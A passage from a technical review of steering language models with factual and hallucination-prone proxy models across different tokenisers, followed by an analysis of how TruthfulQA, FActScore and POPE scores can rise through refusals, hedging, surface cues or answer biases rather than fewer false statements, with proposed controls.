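The shared-token rule would use only the tokens "5" and "6", on which the proxies agree, so it would not steer the target. The byte totals recover the difference between the proxies. If the target gives "5" 40% and "6" 60%, steering at α = 1 raises "5" to 78%.

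The second digit is harder, because the text so far may end in the middle of a proxy token. One shortcut reuses the same list and looks at the second byte of every token that begins with "5". Only 55 has a second byte, so the shortcut gives another 5 a probability of 100% and ignores the 10% that the factual proxy gave to the single digit 5. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes this error with the tokens "is", "isu" and "isk". Once the text has reached "is", the shortcut gives "u" 80% and "k" 20%, because it ignores the chance that the token ended there.

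Another shortcut is to pass "5" to the proxy as a finished token and have it predict the next one. The proxy will almost always predict a full stop, because in its training text two adjacent 5s were always the single token 55. Hayase and colleagues found the same problem in OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After "Hello", it gave the token " world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gave "ld" only 0.05%, although the extra letters should have made "world" far more likely. On English texts cut off at arbitrary points, this shortcut predicted the next character correctly 29% of the time, compared with 82% for ByteSampler.

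### Which tokenisations to keep

The full calculation considers every sequence of tokens that could have produced the text so far. ByteSampler keeps a sequence if it meets these conditions:

- Its text begins with the text so far.
- Only its last token runs past the end of that text.
- The tokeniser would produce exactly this sequence if someone gave it the same text. Such a sequence is *valid*.

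Suppose that after the single token 5, both proxies give a full stop 95% and another 5 the remaining 5%. The software then has these sequences to consider:

| Sequence | Next byte | Factual proxy | Hallucination-prone proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 5, then a full stop | full stop | 10% × 95% = 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5, then 5 | 5 | dropped as invalid | dropped as invalid |

Write P(s) for the total probability of the kept sequences that cover a text s. The probability of the next byte b is then

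p(b | s) = P(s followed by b) / P(s)

The factual proxy gives another 5 a probability of 60 / 69.5 = 86% and the full stop 14%. The hallucination-prone proxy gives them 68% and 32%. If the target gives them 80% and 20%, steering changes these to 92% and 8%. Steering raises the probability that the target writes 55 from 32% to 72%.

This also fixes the Ghent problem. The probability of the single token "Ghent" now counts towards "G", then "h" and so on, instead of disappearing because Qwen has no such token.

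Requiring valid sequences keeps the calculation small, because the tokeniser would produce very few of the many possible token sequences for a text. Most current tokenisers use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. For these tokenisers, a sequence is valid exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is valid, so the software only has to check whether the tokeniser would have joined anything across the boundary in each pair.

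The remaining tree has one long trunk and a few branches at the end, since only the last few bytes are still ambiguous. Each new byte removes the branches that don't match it.

The method is exact except for the probability that a model wrongly gives to invalid sequences, like "5, then 5" above. For the two OLMo 2 models that Hayase and colleagues checked, excluding invalid tokens changed the average prediction loss by less than 0.03%.

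### What it costs

The tree itself adds little computation. In one test, processing a text normally took 23.5 tokens on average, and ByteSampler took 24.2. An older exact method that keeps the invalid sequences would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

Generating one byte at a time is the slow part, because the model has to run for every byte. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 512 bytes in 2.85 seconds normally and in 13.7 seconds through ByteSampler, which is 4.8 times as long. In steering, all three models are slowed this way. Even if two 1B proxies add only a quarter to an 8B target's time, steered text takes about six times as long as ordinary text. Hayase and colleagues mention speculative decoding for bytes as a possible extension, which might recover some of the lost speed.

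The conversion also needs the probability of every token. The 20 candidates that OpenAI returns for some models would give only rough byte totals.

### Proxy-tuning across tokenisers

Hayase and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the difference between OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, and OLMo2-1B, its untuned version. They prompted the chat model with its usual template and the two base models with a plain question-and-answer format.

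| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | OLMo2-1B-Instruct alone | Llama 3.1 8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions), win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), % correct | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions), % correct | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The steered model beats both the base model and the small chat model on GSM8K and MMLU. On AlpacaEval 2 it only ties with the small model, although the paper reports that it consistently beats both.

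The arithmetic result is impressive because neither model alone gets much more than half the problems right, and steering takes the large one past three quarters. The MMLU result needs more careful interpretation. With four options per question, the unsteered score of 27.8% is close to guessing. The base model probably had much more knowledge than that score suggests, because it had no worked examples to follow and had to reason its way to an answer in the expected form. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments with a single vocabulary, most of the knowledge seems to have come from the large model, while the small pair supplied the way of answering.

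This pair consists of a tuned model and its untuned version, so the experiment doesn't test a hallucination-prone proxy. None of the three tests measures how often free-form statements are true. The table lacks two useful comparisons, one with a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B and one with the shared-token rule. Without the shared-token comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the gain required combining the models byte by byte. Both tokenisers seem to derive from the same OpenAI vocabulary and probably split numbers alike, which makes them easier to match than Llama's and Qwen's.

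In a separate experiment, Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of Qwen3 1.7B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. On two-digit arithmetic, the combination scored 97.8%, slightly above Qwen alone (97.4%) and far above the other two (about 83%). So models that split numbers differently can be combined this way without harming arithmetic. The combination scored 71.9% at completing factual statements from Wikidata, against 68.9% for the best single model, but OLMo alone did slightly better on trivia questions. Averaging changes the probabilities less drastically than steering, though, because it never divides by a small probability.

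ByteSampler supports the tokenisers of both Llama 3 and Qwen3, so Zheng's three models could run on it. It adds special markers to the 256 possible bytes as extra candidates. It pairs the markers for the beginning and end of a text automatically, but an operator has to pair the others by hand. Pairing the end-of-turn markers would let the proxies affect the length of the target's answers again.

### Whether α means the same thing

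The offsets for the bytes of a word add up to the offset for the whole word. For a word made of the bytes b₁ to bₙ,

Σₖ [log p⁺(bₖ | b₁…bₖ₋₁) − log p⁻(bₖ | b₁…bₖ₋₁)] = log P⁺(word) − log P⁻(word)

This holds because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, each given the ones before it. Multiplying every byte's offset by α therefore multiplies the word's total offset by α, so a word isn't steered more strongly just because it has more letters. The offsets are also calculated from log probabilities, so the unwanted constant in raw logits doesn't affect them.

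The steered probabilities can still differ, because the software now rescales them after every byte. In this invented example, each city is a single token for all three models and α is 1.

| | Ghent (true) | Genoa | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Factual proxy | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Hallucination-prone proxy | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Steered by token | 80.0% | 2.2% | 17.8% |
| Steered by byte | 58.4% | 1.6% | 40.0% |

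Both proxies give the letter "G" 70%, so steering has no effect on the first letter, and Paris keeps its 40%. At the second letter, steering strongly favours Ghent over Genoa but can no longer take probability from Paris. Rescaling each token instead of the whole answer caused the same kind of error, and smaller steps create more places for it. The error can also go the other way and favour the true answer slightly more. An α chosen for tokens is a reasonable starting point for bytes, but it needs checking.

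The example also shows that always taking the most probable byte can give a different result from always taking the most probable token, even without steering. The target's most probable token is Paris, but its most probable first letter is "G". In practice the difference may be small. On a code-completion test without steering, taking the most probable byte solved 82.4% of the problems and taking the most probable token solved 82.0%.

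### What happens to the plausibility cut-off

Working in bytes affects the cut-off more than it affects α. The cut-off now compares each byte with the most likely byte at that position. With β at 0.1, a name can pass even if it is a tenth as likely as the favourite at two different bytes, which makes it only about a hundredth as likely overall.

The byte rule can also be stricter than the token rule. Suppose the favourite has 40% and the true name has 5%. The token rule keeps the true name because 5% is more than a tenth of 40%. But if other names that share the favourite's first letter bring that letter's total to 60%, the byte rule removes the true name's first letter, because 5% is less than a tenth of 60%.

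An operator can avoid both changes by applying the cut-off to the target's tokens before converting them to bytes. Hayase and colleagues already apply other limits on which tokens the software may pick this way.

### Other ways round the mismatch

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Twist Decoding*, developed the remedy that Liu and colleagues suggested. One model first writes several complete answers, and software cuts them into the other model's tokens. The second model then writes its own answer under the score

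g(z) − λ × (distance to the nearest of those answers)

Here g(z) is the second model's score for its text z, and the distance is the number of positions where the tokens differ. The models then swap roles once. On German medical texts, combining a general translation model with a medical one raised a standard quality score to 81.6, from 80.7 for the medical model alone. Generation took about 1.4 times as long.

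Twist decoding takes little compute, but the models exchange finished text rather than probabilities, so it can't capture how much more probability a factual proxy gives a word than a hallucination-prone one does. Rewarding distance from a false answer would be a poor substitute because it would push the target away from every word in that answer, including the correct ones, and one extra word at the start would shift all the later positions.

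*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) lets each model keep its own tokens but requires the resulting texts to agree. If one model has written "tokenization" and the other only the tokens "token" and "iz", the first waits for the second to catch up. The search for the best agreeing pair of tokens starts with each model's most probable token. This works well for translation, where good models tend to agree. It suits steering less, because the search would start with the subtracted model's most probable tokens, which are the ones to avoid.

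*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation as ByteSampler but converts each model to the largest vocabulary that all of them share. For Llama and Qwen, common words would stay whole and years would become single digits. In effect this fixes the shared-token rule, because the probability of an unshared token passes to the shared pieces that spell it. Averaging models this way gave accuracy comparable to averaging by byte, with less computation. Although the method uses an approximation for speed and the paper tests averaging, not subtraction, it still looks like the most promising option for a pair like Zheng's.

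Combining models byte by byte is unnecessary if the proxies share the target's tokeniser. Northeastern University's *Proxy Tuning*, a course notebook, points out that Llama 3.2 1B has the same tokeniser as Llama 3.1 8B, so Zheng could have kept the Llama proxies and changed the target. Requiring a shared tokeniser limits the choice of models, and some targets have no small model in the same family.

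In that case, someone could retrain a small model to use the target's vocabulary. *TokAlign++* (2026) replaced Pythia models' vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with Gemma's 256,000 and reports that the models kept 98.2% of their abilities. The loss matters less for steering if the small model is converted before the factual and hallucination training, because both proxies then start with the same damage and the subtraction should remove much of it.

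## Whether higher factuality scores mean fewer false statements

Most of the evidence for steering with two proxies is scores on TruthfulQA and FActScore. Both scores can rise without the model stating any new facts. In one published comparison, a TruthfulQA score rose by 17 points while false answers became more common.

### What TruthfulQA counts

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then added 380 more without testing them on the model.

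In the open form of the test, the model writes an answer and a grader judges whether it is *true* and whether it is *informative*. The answer is true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true. It is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both true and informative. For the best GPT-3 set-up, the figures were 58% and 21%, so nearly two thirds of its true answers were uninformative.

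In the multiple-choice form, a higher MC1 or MC2 score means only that the true answers on the list became more likely relative to the false ones. The model might still write an answer that isn't on the list.

Suppose a model gives informative answers to ten questions, and four of them are true. This is what happens to its open-form scores if it changes how it answers but learns nothing:

| Change in behaviour | True | Informative | Both |
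|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Declines three questions it would get wrong | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Answers those three with "that depends on several factors", and the grader accepts this as informative | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Declines all ten | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Refusing doesn't raise the combined score, but hedging can if the grader is lenient. Proxy-tuning moved towards the second row at higher strengths.

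Grading errors also limit how small a difference the test can detect. Lin and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with people on 90–96% of answers, and two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference judgements. Most of the steering methods in Zheng's open-form results score within two points of each other.

### What FActScore leaves out

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who check claims against Wikipedia, define the score of one answer y as

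f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the requests it doesn't refuse. A trivial claim has the same weight as an important one.

Suppose a model writes about one famous person and one obscure one. The table shows how many of its claims Wikipedia supports. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the model writes | Famous person | Obscure person | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
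|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both biographies in full | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Only the first half of each | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Only the famous person's | 16 of 20 | declined | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Both, with four wrong details in each made vague enough to be right | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 70% | 28 | 12 |
| Both, with ten trivial true claims added to each | 26 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 67% | 40 | 20 |

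The second, third and fourth rows contain fewer errors, which has some value, but the reader also learns less. The last row still contains all the errors.

The first three rows follow patterns that Min and colleagues found in real biographies. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, so stopping early raises the score. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so declining obscure names also raises it. Overall, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined 14.2% of requests and InstructGPT declined almost none. If each refusal counts as zero, the scores are 50.0% and 42.3%, and the gap shrinks by about half.

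An unsupported claim isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Thirteen each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Seven were claims that the relevant page would probably have mentioned if they were true, five were matters of opinion, and three were annotators' mistakes. The last two were an irrelevant remark and an error in Wikipedia.

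### Passing TruthfulQA without reading the question

The multiple-choice form has a different weakness. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the question. If two options say the same thing in different words, neither can be the single right answer, and among the rest the odd one out is usually correct.

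*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the test's developers, points out that this shortcut works only if a model sees all the options together, while MC1 originally scored each option separately. It also introduces a version with one true and one false answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models did better on this version than on the old one, so the extra options had apparently not been helping them. This is fairly reassuring about MC1 results such as ICD's, where software scores the supplied answers one by one.

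The revised version still has a shortcut that works without comparing the options. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple classifier six facts about each answer, including its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. The classifier was given no information about the question or the answer's meaning, yet it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

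According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Someone who always picked the answer that opens with a negation, and tossed a coin when neither or both did, would be right about 59.5% of the time, which is 50% plus half the 19-point difference. This imbalance is partly unavoidable in a test about misconceptions, because "no" is often the right reply to one.

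Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small Qwen model, trained on the answers alone, picked the true answer 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge, since a model can recognise "coughing can stop a heart attack" as false without seeing the question.

They then removed the pairs that helped their classifier most. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%, and 14 ordinary models kept nearly the same ranking as on the full test (a rank correlation of 0.915). Comparisons between ordinary models therefore seem fairly reliable. This doesn't necessarily extend to a steering pair of models, because its training rewards whatever separates true answers from false ones.

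### Learning the look of a true answer

A pair can raise MC1 by learning that true answers tend to deny things. Suppose the target model gives the false answer to the coughing question three times the probability of the true one, which begins with "No". If the pair gives "No" an offset of 1.5 on every question, the odds of the true answer rise by a factor of about 4.5, which makes it the more likely answer even if the pair has no information about heart attacks. The same offset works against the true answer when the false one begins with "No", but in TruthfulQA about four times as many true answers as false ones begin that way.

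Matching the length and style of the training answers doesn't prevent this. Zheng had GPT-4o mini put one key error into each correct answer. For "No, coughing cannot stop a heart attack", the obvious false version is "Yes, coughing can stop a heart attack". The two sentences match in length and style, but only the true one is a denial. A model with 1 billion parameters will probably learn to prefer denials more easily than it will learn medical facts. The training set would also need questions whose true answer is "yes".

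HaluEval, the source of training data for ICD and CDT, has a much cruder difference between its true and false answers, which is their length. Namjoo and colleagues found that its false answers to questions average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. Their classifier correctly ranks a random pair of one true and one false answer about 97% of the time. The length difference doesn't explain the gains of ICD and CDT on TruthfulQA, where the true answers are slightly longer than the false ones. It is more of a concern when the target model writes its own answers, because a pair of small models trained on this data could push it towards replying with only a name.

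*Judging by the Cover* provides direct evidence that models learn these surface features. It collected 131 questions on which the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length and the true answer is a plain assertion. Llama-3.2-3B, trained to recognise TruthfulQA's true answers, got only 26.7% of these right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on the cleaned 476 pairs, it got 45.0%. It was a classifier and wrote no text, but Zheng's proxies come from the same family, are about a third of its size, and also learn from true and false answers.

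### A shift towards "Yes"

The most thorough tests of whether contrastive decoding corrects errors concern models that read images. These models sometimes describe objects that are not there. Several methods try to prevent this by running the same model twice, once normally and once on damaged input, and steering away from the second result:

steered logits = z + α(z − z*)

Here z* stands for the logits from the damaged run. To produce that run, *visual contrastive decoding* (VCD) adds noise to the image. *Instruction contrastive decoding* (also usually abbreviated ICD, but unrelated to induce-then-contrast decoding) adds a misleading instruction. *Self-introspective decoding* (SID) keeps only the parts of the image least important to the model. All three methods apply a plausibility cut-off.

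Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested them on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for exactly half of the questions. The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two sets of images when it always outputs the most probable token.

| | Unsteered | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: correct | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
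| COCO: says "Yes" | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA: correct | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA: says "Yes" | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model say "Yes" more often. This helped on COCO, where it had said "Yes" too rarely, and hurt on GQA, where it already said it too often. Yin and colleagues also tried two sham methods unrelated to hallucination. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on COCO to 87.6%. Changing every close call to "Yes" raised it to 89.6%, more than VCD did.

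They also found that the cut-off alone affects accuracy when the model samples tokens at random. In their example, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that isn't in the picture. A cut-off of 0.1 removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, here 9.12%, so the model always answers "No", which is correct. On another part of GQA, the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while the full methods reached 84.9% to 86.6%.

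Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucinations. VCD still scored 1.2 points higher than the cut-off alone in that test, but it also raised the share of "Yes" answers from 45.6% to 52.5%, and the more even split between "Yes" and "No" could account for the difference.

### Looking inside the model

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined how the same three methods act inside a model and on longer text. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, handles images as well as text.) They used LLaVA-v1.5-7B and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, with α set to 1 and the cut-off usually set to 0.1.

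They first asked LLaVA 9,000 POPE questions and separated its correct "Yes" answers from its false ones. A method that reduces hallucination should lower the score of "Yes" when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present. The table shows how much each method changed the score of "Yes" relative to "No", on the logit scale. In the last column, 50% means that the method doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

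| Method | Shift when the object is absent | Shift when it is present | Chance that the shift ranks a false "Yes" as more doubtful than a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 52% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | −0.17 | −0.06 | 64% |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 69% |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "Yes". Instruction contrastive decoding moved false answers in the right direction, but far too little to change a typical one.

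LLaVA had the information it needed, since a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity from the eighth layer onwards to determine whether the object was there. But the damaged run contained much of the same information, so subtracting that run cancelled most of the useful signal.

To check whether this negative result came from a weak test, Bendre and colleagues added an artificial shift that does separate the two groups. Their measure detected it even when it was 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' own shifts. They also replaced the methods with one fixed number, added to "Yes" on every question. The best number gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for the unsteered model, and beat all three methods.

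In the test of longer text, each model described 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the photograph, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Random sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
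| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation, was best for every model. The cut-off works by making random sampling more like greedy decoding. On a separate set of 60 questions about images, greedy decoding also did better than random sampling, with or without the cut-off.

In the last control, they replaced the logit differences with random numbers of similar average and spread, and kept the cut-off. Invented objects appeared in 51.4% of LLaVA's descriptions when the random numbers had VCD's spread and 51.5% when they had SID's, no worse than with the real differences. They conclude that the reported gains come from a change in decoding behaviour, and that new methods should have to beat greedy decoding and random controls like these.

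The conclusion is convincing for VCD but somewhat too strong for SID. SID's shift separated false from correct answers better than chance. Bendre and colleagues note that whether an answer was hallucinated explains under 3% of the variation in the shift, but false answers were only 7% of the "Yes" answers, which keeps that figure low. They also report that every method raised the logits of invented objects more often than it lowered them, but this means little on its own because adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the probabilities. On average, SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of invented ones in all three models, while VCD did the opposite. SID seems to carry some useful information, but not enough to beat greedy decoding.

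### How far this carries over to text

Neither study tested a text-only model or a model trained to hallucinate. The second omission matters because training on falsehoods can create a contrast that damaged input does not. In ICD, prompting for false answers barely changed MC1, while training on them raised it by nearly nine points.

Greedy decoding can't explain the multiple-choice gains of ICD and CDT either, because that test involves no sampling. It could explain part of a gain in written text. Zheng applies no cut-off, but an offset can have a similar effect. Suppose the target gives its most likely token a probability of 60%, and the offset raises that token's logit by 1 relative to the alternative. The probability then rises to about 80%. If the most likely token is usually right, random sampling will make fewer mistakes, even though steering hasn't changed which token is most likely.

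A plausible counterpart in text to the shift towards "Yes" is a shift towards denial. I know of no comparable sham test for a factual and a hallucination-prone proxy.

In their survey of decoding methods, however, Wang and colleagues write that advanced decoding strategies can effectively reduce hallucination. The survey relies on the gains that each method's developers report. The best result for text is probably ICD's 2.5-point gain in FActScore, which neither refusals nor shorter answers explain.

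*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and reports gains in text models, though some gains came with losses on other measures. DoLa, which contrasts a model's own layers, raised the share of LLaMA-33B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the model was wrong more often. ITI, which shifts a model's internal activity, raised LLaMA-7B's share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3% but made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text.

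These are real changes, and the DoLa result shows that a higher score doesn't always come from caution. Huang also warns that a deliberately weakened model may have lost ordinary language ability along with whatever else separates it from the normal model. If a hallucination-prone proxy has this problem, subtracting it would reward fluent text as well as true text.

### Controls for a fair test

Each of these explanations suggests a control. Four of them need only extra runs:

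- Use the same model as both proxies, with the same prompt. The offset is zero, so the score has to match the unsteered model's. In DSCC-HS the corresponding row was almost 11 points higher.
- Use an unrelated pair, for instance one small model tuned to write formally and another informally, and scale its offset to the same average size. If it helps as much as the factual pair, the training on true and false answers isn't responsible. A fixed bonus for words like "no" and "myth" would test the shift towards denial.
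- Let the factual proxy answer alone. Zheng's did better than the unsteered target, so the steered model should have to beat both.
- Pick tokens greedily with and without steering, and use the same cut-off, if any, for both.

A model can give fewer wrong answers simply by refusing more questions. Huang separates the share of questions a model answers, C, from its error rate on those questions, R. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is C × R. Suppose the unsteered model answers 95% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong, while the steered one answers 70% and gets 35% wrong. Wrong answers fall from 38% of all questions to 24.5%. But if the unsteered model answered only 70% at its old error rate, the figure would be 28%, so 10 of the 13.5 percentage points come from refusing more often. For a fair comparison, the unsteered model should withhold its least confident answers until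 both models refuse equally often. For biographies, the number of supported claims should appear next to the FActScore.

Steering can also introduce new errors that the net gain doesn't show. DSCC-HS got 183 more TruthfulQA questions right than the unsteered target, which got 224 right and 593 wrong. It could have done so by correcting 183 answers and spoiling none, or by correcting 300 and spoiling 117, more than half of the answers that were right before. Huang proposes reporting the rates of corrected and spoiled answers separately, and Yin and colleagues ask for the same.

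The test questions must be new to the proxies, and different wordings of one question should all be in the training set or all in the test set. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have not trained on any of it, and they did not use it to tune prompts or settings for their own baselines. By that standard, α must also be tuned on other data. Some questions should have a plain assertion as the true answer, so that a model doesn't score higher just because it tends to deny claims.

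Finally, the target should be a current model running with its normal template and settings. Lin and colleagues chose many of the TruthfulQA questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested on the revised version, was probably close to human performance. That leaves little room to show an improvement on the benchmark, although leading models still guess when they lack the answer.

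The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a factual test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. In results from around September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 24% of the questions and declined only about 9%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model about the size of Zheng's proxies, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so a small model can score very well by declining nearly everything. Used as a factual proxy, such a model would mostly steer the target toward refusing.
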